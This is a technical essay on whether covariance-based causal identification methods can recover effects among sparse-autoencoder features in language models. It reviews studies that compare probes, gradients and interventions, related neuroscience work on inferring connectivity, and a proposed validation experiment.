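An SAE can create rank constraints of its own. If 16,000 latents read a 1,024-dimensional residual stream, their pre-activations are linear functions of that stream, so the covariance matrix of those pre-activations has rank at most 1,024. This limit could lead a rank-based method to report hidden causes that don't exist.

*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists exclusive-or relations among the violations of faithfulness. In such a relation, a feature C is on when exactly one of two other features is on, and off otherwise. If those two features are independent and each is on for half of the inputs, C is uncorrelated with both.

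### Causal graphs learned from network features

Several groups have nevertheless tried to learn causal graphs from activations. The most direct attempt for SAE latents is Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz's *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026). They averaged the layer-12 activations of GPT-2 Medium over each prompt and trained a TopK SAE with 256 latents on the averages. They kept the 64 most frequently active latents and fitted an acyclic linear model with a penalty on the number and size of its edges. With 300 prompts from each of three reasoning datasets, they obtained graphs with 226 to 260 edges.

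These edges can hardly be direct effects in the network, because all the latents come from one layer and the correct graph has no edges except any that the TopK step creates. The fitted edges more likely reflect the latents' shared dependence on the prompt and on earlier layers. Their directions are also doubtful, because the fitting procedure penalises errors in all latents equally, and Ni warns that methods which infer direction from error variances depend on the units of measurement.

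Meherab and colleagues report that ablating the latents with the most outgoing edges has 5.7 times the effect of ablating random ones. But they calculate this effect inside the fitted linear model, by setting a latent to zero and multiplying by the estimated coefficients, without rerunning GPT-2. The score therefore measures the size of the fitted coefficients. As the paper acknowledges, random latents often have no outgoing edges, which makes their effect zero and the ratio large.

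In *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, Song, Sun and colleagues (2025) learn the features and the graph together. Their linear model has edges between concepts at the same token and edges from earlier tokens to later ones. They prove that the concepts and the graph are identifiable if, among other conditions, the graph is sparse and the noise terms are independent. Independent noise rules out hidden common causes. The concepts again come from a single layer, so when the text is fixed, neither kind of edge can be a direct effect in the network's computation. Song and colleagues more modestly describe the same-token edges as semantic or syntactic relationships. They justify the linear model partly by noting that existing nonlinear methods run out of memory with a few hundred concepts.

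Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) avoid the single-layer problem in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*. They trained five small networks to decide whether a number is divisible by 6, then recorded all 96 hidden neurons in three layers. Their method allows edges only from earlier to later layers and routes all effects through a few learned factors. When the method used three factors, one of them had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. The match with divisibility by 3 was weaker, scoring 0.32 on a measure that also captures nonlinear dependence, but no unrelated divisor scored above 0.14.

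Saulus and colleagues' identifiability theorem assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. The second assumption is reasonable here, because the unmeasured input digits act directly only on the first layer. Faithfulness is harder to defend, because each layer is a deterministic function of the one before. The factors' correlations with known concepts are encouraging, but the researchers leave to future work a test of whether intervening on the factors changes the network's behaviour as the learned graph predicts.

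Researchers can also work with concepts in the text instead of activations. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) has a language model extract concepts from its inputs and write counterfactual versions, then builds a graph that runs from the concepts to the model's predictions. The evidence comes from changing the inputs, and the graph can contain cycles. None of these studies uses a half-trek criterion, and no published work appears to apply one to network features.

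### The circularity objection

Covariances cannot establish most absent edges, so a researcher would have to use the network itself to determine which edges are absent, and this may make the covariances redundant. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, an early attempt to build causal models of image classifiers, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) noted that a network's structure and weights already give a causal model of its neurons. They built a second model only because people could not understand the first, and they fitted the second using interventions.

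If a researcher wants only the effect of B on C, ruling out a direct effect of A on C takes about as much work as measuring the wanted effect. Ruling it out from the weights means adding up every path from A to C that avoids B, and computing the effect of B on C from the same weights would take no more work. An experiment could instead change A, hold B fixed and check whether C changes, but changing B would take about the same effort and would measure the effect of B on C. Covariances therefore help only if the absence of a direct effect from A to C is known without this work, as it is when layer order or the attention mask rules it out.

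The balance changes when there are many effects. With 50 upstream features, 50 downstream features and ten hidden causes that act on both layers, the earlier two-layer result implies that knowing 55 suitably placed absent edges is enough to determine all 2,500 effects in a linear model. Intervening on one upstream feature measures its effects on all 50 downstream features at once, so 50 interventions would measure all the effects directly. The 55 absent edges involve at least ten upstream features, so finding them by experiment takes at least ten interventions. Using absent edges therefore reduces the number of interventions by at most a factor of five.

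The edges do not need to be absent, because subtracting a measured effect from its regression coefficient leaves the confounding bias whether or not the effect is zero. Intervening on ten upstream features would therefore usually give enough equations to remove the bias from all the other coefficients. Ten interventions would still be enough with 10,000 upstream features, so this approach could avoid many more interventions in that case.

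This argument depends on the linear model and on knowing the number of hidden causes. If SAE error contributes hundreds of them, the researcher needs hundreds of interventions. Gradients are also a strong alternative, since 50 backward passes give the local effects of all upstream features on 50 downstream ones. To be worth using, covariances would have to provide something that gradients do not, such as an average effect over the range in which the features naturally vary.

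Researchers can also use covariances to check a graph derived from the weights. Suppose they keep 100 features, discard all small weights between them and end up with 300 edges, directed and bidirected together. If the graph passes the half-trek criterion, 300 of the 4,950 equations are used to determine the parameters, and the other 4,650 can test the graph. A large violation means that the discarded weights, the unmeasured features or the nonlinearities matter on ordinary inputs, which researchers could not learn from the weights between the 100 features alone.

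With 10 million independent samples, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.0003, so such tests would reject almost any linear graph if the relationships were even slightly curved. The researcher should therefore look at how large the violations are and how much the estimated effects change between different valid formulas. Agreement between formulas is weaker evidence than disagreement, because an unmeasured near-copy of the cause can bias all of them equally.

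## Experiments that compare covariance-based estimates with interventions or known wiring

No published experiment appears to have tested a half-trek formula on network features. The nearest evidence comes from studies that compare simpler statistics with interventions in language models, and from neuroscience studies that tried to recover the known wiring of simulated circuits from their activity.

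### Probes and gradients in four language models

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues compared observational estimates with interventions on SAE latents. They used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with one SAE per model, applied to the residual stream near the middle of the model. Their eleven tasks include naming a country's capital or language, finding antonyms, continuing a pattern from examples and adding two numbers. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to measure effects. The output for every task was the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations for that task.

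All estimates compare prompts within groups that share the same task, answer and length in tokens, so the answer and the prompt length cannot confound the results below. Without this restriction, differences between groups would account for most of a typical regression coefficient (63 to 82 per cent, depending on the model).

For each latent, the study predicts in two ways how steering the model along the latent's direction will change the output. The probe coefficient is the slope from regressing the output on the projection of the final token's activation vector onto that direction. The attribution is the average gradient of the output along the same direction, which takes one backward pass per prompt. The study then steers the model or ablates the latent and records the actual change.

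| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Steering effect as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 0.76% | 0.37% | 0.25% | 0.34% |
| Ablation effects with the sign that the gradient predicts | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Ablation effects with the sign that the probe predicts | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
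| Average error of the gradient's ablation predictions | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
| Average error of the probe's ablation predictions | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |

The second row covers up to ten latents per task with the largest probe coefficients. The other rows cover latents chosen by FDFI, a method that ranks features by importance while allowing for correlations among them. In the median, the probe coefficient is 22 to 36 times the attribution for the FDFI latents, and 130 to 400 times the measured steering effect for the latents with the largest coefficients. Guo and colleagues re-estimated the coefficients on new prompts, so selecting latents whose coefficients were large by chance cannot explain the second gap. For small steering steps, the attribution matched the measured effect to within about 0.1 per cent in the median.

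The probes' sign scores are worse than guessing mainly because a prediction of zero counts as wrong. A latent that is inactive at the final token gets a prediction of zero, even if it matters at earlier tokens. Probes that average over token positions largely avoid this, but their predictions still disagree in sign with the attribution for 16 to 54 per cent of latents.

Some of these disagreements are sampling noise. Even among latents whose probe coefficient and attribution both differed significantly from zero, the signs conflicted for 27 of 141 FDFI latents and 22 of 80 latents with large coefficients. There is stronger evidence for the difference in size. None of the 20,000 simulations per model, which set the true coefficient equal to the attribution and added noise, produced a median ratio as small as the observed one.

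### Three sources of the gap

Guo and colleagues prove an exact formula for the difference:

probe prediction − attribution = curvature + omitted variables − edit–gradient covariance.

The curvature term, which they call the Stein residual, is the error from using a regression slope in place of the average gradient. By Stein's lemma, it vanishes if the activations are Gaussian, and it also vanishes if the response is linear. The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's input covaries with parts of the activation that the intervention leaves alone. The last term matters for ablation, which changes some prompts more than others, and is zero for steering by a fixed amount. Each of their three examples isolates one term:

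| Activation | Output | Intervention | Probe | Attribution | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1 | x³ | Raise x by 1 | 1 | 3 | Curvature |
| (x, x) | Second coordinate | Raise the first coordinate by 1 | 1 | 0 | Omitted variable |
| x is 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | Edit–gradient covariance |

In the first and third examples, both values of x are equally likely. In the third, the probe correctly predicts the effect of the ablation. The output falls from 1 to 0 on half of the inputs and stays at 0 on the rest, so the average change is −0.5. The attribution extrapolates the gradient at x = 2 down to zero, so it predicts twice the actual effect. The two predictions can therefore differ even when the probe is right.

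A half-trek correction is meant to remove confounding, which corresponds most closely to the omitted-variable term. For the FDFI latents under steering, the median size of that term was 41 to 59 per cent of the probe coefficient, depending on the model. The curvature term was larger, at 58 to 92 per cent. Even if a half-trek formula removed the omitted-variable term completely, the remaining error would be about 13 to 29 times the attribution, judging by the medians, because the attribution is only about 3 to 5 per cent of the coefficient.

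That discouraging figure is for effects on the final output, with half of the model's layers in between. A half-trek formula would estimate the direct effect of one feature on another. If the target is a pre-activation in the next layer, the response should be much closer to linear and the curvature term much smaller. Guo and colleagues also used probes that read one latent at a time, without instruments or residuals, so they did not test the half-trek method.

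### Directions that natural activations do not explore

Even without curvature or confounding, a sample of prompts may not contain the variation needed to identify an effect. Suppose two prompts have activation vectors x₁ and x₂, and v is a unit vector perpendicular to x₁ − x₂. Adding t vᵀ(x − x₁) to the model's response function leaves both outputs unchanged for any number t, but changes the effect of a unit step along v by t.

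Guo and colleagues prove more generally that if the average edit an intervention makes lies even partly outside the space spanned by differences between natural activations, observational data are compatible with an effect of any size and sign. The proof assumes that the candidate response functions include those formed by additions like the one above. The result covers correlations, rank tests and probe coefficients, and would also cover half-trek estimates.

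Each group of comparable evaluation prompts in the experiment had at most eleven members, so differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions. More than 99.9 per cent of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside that space. A larger sample would span more dimensions, so this percentage is specific to the experiment rather than a property of the models. Linear structural equation models rule out the problem by assuming that each feature has some variation of its own. If a feature has no such variation in the data, its denominator in a half-trek formula may be zero.

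Observational scores can still help find candidates. Guo and colleagues had each method choose up to ten latents per task, then ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects than sets chosen by plain correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, by 0.95 standard deviations on average. They had larger effects than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the average difference was only 0.49 standard deviations, and its confidence interval included zero. FDFI may have done better than plain correlation because it allows for correlations among latents, although it also chose its latents from a larger set of prompts.

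Ablating a highly ranked latent can still have little effect. In Gemma-2-9B, FDFI ranked one latent first of 39 for the language task, but ablating it on the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was a quarter of the size.

### Latents that match a feature but do not respond to it

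All of this assumes that a latent measures the feature it appears to represent. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) tests this assumption in a toy model that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions. The model represents 22 of the features and drops the rest. Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the eight-dimensional activations and matched each feature to the latent whose direction was most similar, ignoring sign.

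In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a degraded SAE. Some of these latents had a cosine similarity of almost 1 with their feature, so comparing directions would have counted them as near-perfect matches.

One cause is that the toy model often stores two features, x₁ and x₂, in opposite directions. A latent that reads this axis and discards negative values computes max(0, x₁ − x₂). When only x₂ is present, the latent is zero, so ablating it changes nothing, but steering in the opposite direction still produces x₂. In five such pairs, Bal found that ablation had exactly zero effect while steering changed the intended feature strongly and specifically. The other cause occurs in TopK SAEs, where other latents can keep the matching one out of the top k.

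Covariances would miss x₂ almost entirely. In Bal's data, each feature is zero on 95 per cent of inputs and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the rest. For an idealised pair that shares an axis with no other features, the correlation between x₂ and the latent is therefore only about −0.03. If x₂ affects several later features, it becomes a hidden common cause of them, even though a researcher who compared directions would believe the dictionary contains it.

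Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts. Only seven had a closely matching latent, and one of those latents was inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often such latents are inert in real models. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that the dictionary had merged or missed many of them.

### Recovering the wiring of simulated neurons

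Neuroscientists have worked on a similar problem for decades, usually with most of the circuit unrecorded. In simulations, they can compare their methods' estimates with the wiring they chose.

Das and Fiete's *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020) found a bias in inferred connectivity that more data does not remove. Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that the bias persists even with access to every neuron, so it does not require hidden causes. According to Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020), the usual error is to infer connections that do not exist, which happens when the neurons are strongly correlated and the statistical model differs from the process that generated the data.

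When two predictors are strongly correlated, a small error in the form of a regression model can produce a large false effect. Suppose we regress C on A and B, each with variance 1. Only B affects C, but C's response is slightly curved, which leaves a term that the linear model cannot fit. This term has covariance 0.02 with A and zero with B. If the correlation between A and B is ρ, the regression gives A a false coefficient of 0.02/(1 − ρ²), which is about 0.03 when ρ is 0.5 but 1.0 when ρ is 0.99. Network features that read nearly the same signal from the residual stream could easily be as strongly correlated as in the second case.

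Das and Fiete's remedy is to suppress the network briefly and record it while it is far from its usual state. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) quotes them as finding that simple methods applied to such recordings can outperform sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. Suppressing the network is an intervention, although much cruder than stimulating each neuron separately.

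Later work links similar errors to non-identifiability. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* examined models that explain a neuron's activity jointly by external stimuli, other recorded neurons and hidden sources. When several parameter values fit equally well, common procedures produced systematic errors rather than merely noisy estimates. Accurately choosing which parameters to set to zero before estimation reduced these errors. Those zeros correspond to absent edges in a graph, which the half-trek criteria also require.

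Wakhloo and Mizera (2026) recovered connections more successfully in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*. They simulated 800 excitatory and 200 inhibitory neurons, each with about 100 inputs, and analysed 5.6 hours of activity from only 200 of the 1,000 neurons. The recovered connection strengths had a correlation of 0.86 with the true ones for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory connections.

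The method works because signals take time to pass through connections. Wakhloo and Mizera prove that, for a large network in a steady and unsynchronised state, the correlations at each frequency follow a formula of the same form as the covariance formula for linear structural equation models, even though each neuron is nonlinear. In their type of neuron, the contribution of a direct connection falls with frequency f as f^−1.5, while contributions from two-step paths and shared outside inputs fall as f^−3. Doubling the frequency therefore divides the direct contribution by about 2.8 and the others by 8. At high enough frequencies, the correlations mostly reflect direct connections, regardless of which neurons are missing from the recording.

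A transformer's forward pass has no comparable timing information to separate direct from indirect effects. A feature has one value per token, and a later layer's value at that token combines the effects of one-step and ten-step paths. The earlier result is evidence that covariances can reveal wiring when most of the network is hidden, but it depends on timing information that ordinary activation covariances do not contain.

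### An instrument from the refractory period

In optogenetics, researchers make neurons sensitive to light and then stimulate them with flashes. A flash usually activates many neurons at once, so if another neuron responds, any of the stimulated ones could be the cause. *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics* (Lepperød, Stöber et al., 2023) proposes using an instrumental variable to separate their effects.

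A neuron that has just fired cannot fire again for a few milliseconds. Whether a particular neuron is in this refractory period when a flash arrives is close to random. Being refractory affects whether the neuron fires in response to the flash, but should have little other influence on the neurons downstream, so it can serve as an instrument for that neuron's effect on them. In early simulations of integrate-and-fire neurons, estimates using this instrument had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.01 for naive estimates.

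The 2023 version adds difference-in-differences, an econometric method that compares changes over time between groups. In its assessment, eLife calls the simulation evidence solid, given enough data, but the method's practical use unclear. The instrument is weak, and its validity depends on biophysical assumptions. Even so, the work gives an example of a credible instrument, because the researchers derived the missing effect from a known mechanism instead of inferring it from the correlations they wanted to explain.

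### The case for interventions and its limits

Joshi and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that causal claims about a model's components need interventions, because observation alone establishes only associations. In *CRAFT* (2026), Zhu, Zeng and colleagues apply this reasoning to medical models that process both images and text, to find out which attention heads let a misleading sentence override a correct diagnosis. A head's activity may predict this failure only because both depend on something else in the input, such as an ambiguous image.

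They copy activations from a run without the misleading sentence into a run that contains it. The copied value doesn't depend on the misleading sentence, and the image and question stay the same, so if the output changes, the copied activation must have caused the change. Half-trek formulas need a list of hidden causes and some absent edges, or at least a graph that implies them. The intervention needs neither, so it is better evidence for a particular effect in a network we can access.

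Interventions are imperfect evidence because, as Grant and colleagues demonstrated, copied and ablated activations can be unlike any that occur on natural inputs. Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest that the size of the intervention matters most. When they steered by a latent's maximum activation, the attribution usually predicted the measured effect well. At five times that distance, the measured effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half for 65 to 74 per cent of the FDFI latents.

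The effect of ablating several latents at once can also differ from the sum of their individual effects. On a prompt about Italy's most widely spoken language, the gradient predictions for ten latents summed to an increase of 0.32 standard deviations in the log-probability of "Italian", but ablating them together decreased it by 0.07 standard deviations.

Later components can also compensate for an intervention, because they read the altered residual stream. McGrath and colleagues reported in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Zhu and colleagues write that a researcher can zero one head without "compensatory redistribution among remaining heads". This is true of heads in the same layer, which run in parallel, but not necessarily of heads in later layers.

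Suppose a feature B lies between 1 and 3 on natural inputs, a backup feature D equals max(0, 1 − B), and the output is B + D. D is zero on natural inputs, so regressing the output on B gives the correct direct effect of 1. Ablating B when it equals 2, by setting it to zero, raises D to 1. The output then falls only from 2 to 1, which suggests an effect of 0.5 per unit. Holding D at zero during the ablation would give the correct effect, but this requires knowing about D.

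In this example, the gradient at natural activations is also 1. Using gradients avoids large departures from the natural distribution and the compensation that those departures trigger, but gradients cannot predict the outcome of a large change.

Even a correct intervention can be misinterpreted. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated MOS 6502, a processor with 3,510 transistors and fully known wiring. They removed one transistor at a time while the processor ran three video games, and found some transistors that only one game needed. Calling these the transistors for that game would be a mistake, because each performs a simple operation that isn't specific to the game. The removals showed what breaks without a given transistor, but not what that transistor directly does to the next one.

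### The missing experiment

A direct test of half-trek formulas would use a network whose weights are known, hide part of it, and check whether covariances of the rest recover the right effects. The simplest version would go as follows:

1. Build a linear network with sparse weights, including some connections that skip layers. Let one "topic" input feed features in every layer, and give each feature a private input.
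2. Hide the topic, the private inputs and a random selection of features.
3. Calculate the true semi-direct effects among the remaining features from the weights.
4. Use the true graph to find out which effects the criteria certify, and estimate those effects from samples of several sizes.
5. Compare the errors with those of ordinary regression on the same effects.

The private inputs supply the independent noise that the theorems assume. If only the topic and the private inputs are hidden, we can apply the latent-factor half-trek criterion of Barber and colleagues and its extension in *Identifying Direct Causal Effects in Latent Factor Models*. Hidden features in the middle of the network have causes of their own, so handling them requires Sturma and Drton's latent-subgraph criterion.

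The third step matters because a single weight leaves out any paths through hidden features, so scoring against the weights alone would count some correct estimates as errors.

The scores should measure error in the size of effects, because estimates that are all 30 times too large would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. Varying the sample size helps separate sampling error, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of samples, from bias caused by a wrong assumption, which levels off. The results should also include the share of effects that meet the criteria for being estimated, since a method that gets five effects right and leaves 500 others unestimated has limited use.

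The test needs cases in which the method should fail. One is the fully connected two-layer network with a shared hidden cause, which should not meet the criteria for identifiability because two sets of effects fit its covariances. Another is a graph from which the experimenter has deleted one real edge. Researchers who study trained networks will rarely have a perfect graph, so how much one mistake in the graph distorts the estimates may matter more than how accurate they are when the graph is correct.

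In the linear version, the formulas are almost certain to work if the samples are large and the denominators are not too small. Tests on more realistic networks would be more informative. Replacing the linear units with ReLUs would test the effect of curvature. Removing the private inputs would test whether the formulas still work when all variation comes from a shared input, as it does in a trained model. The experimenter should make these changes separately so that a failure can be traced to a specific assumption.

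For a nonlinear network, the experimenter also has to decide what counts as the true effect before seeing the estimates. The average gradient and the effect of ablation can differ several-fold for a sparse feature, so an experimenter who chose between them afterward could pick whichever one matched the estimates better.

A harder version would withhold the graph as well. The algorithm in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders* (Yu and Honorio, 2026) could then estimate it. The algorithm splits the inverse covariance matrix into a sparse part, which reflects connections among the measured variables, and a low-rank part, which reflects a few hidden causes. It then finds variables with no outgoing arrows and works backwards from them. For p variables, s edges and r hidden causes, the number of samples it needs grows with the larger of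 s log p and rp. With 100 features, 300 edges and five hidden causes, s log p is about 1,400 and rp is 500, before multiplying by an unknown constant. Text provides far more samples than that, so sample size is less of a concern than the assumptions that the model is linear and that there are few hidden causes.

The next step would be to test a trained network, such as one of Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers. An experimenter could hide part of its string-closing circuit and compare the covariance-based estimates with both the weights and the results of interventions.

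SAE latents in an ordinary language model should be tested last, because their dictionary error may contain too many hidden causes for any of the criteria to be met. The setup of Guo and colleagues could provide the reference values, and each of their analyses took at most about two GPU-hours per model. The setup would need a second SAE at a later layer to supply target features, and probably a third at an earlier layer to supply instruments. It would also need many more comparable prompts, because groups of eleven are too small to estimate covariances reliably for even a modest graph.
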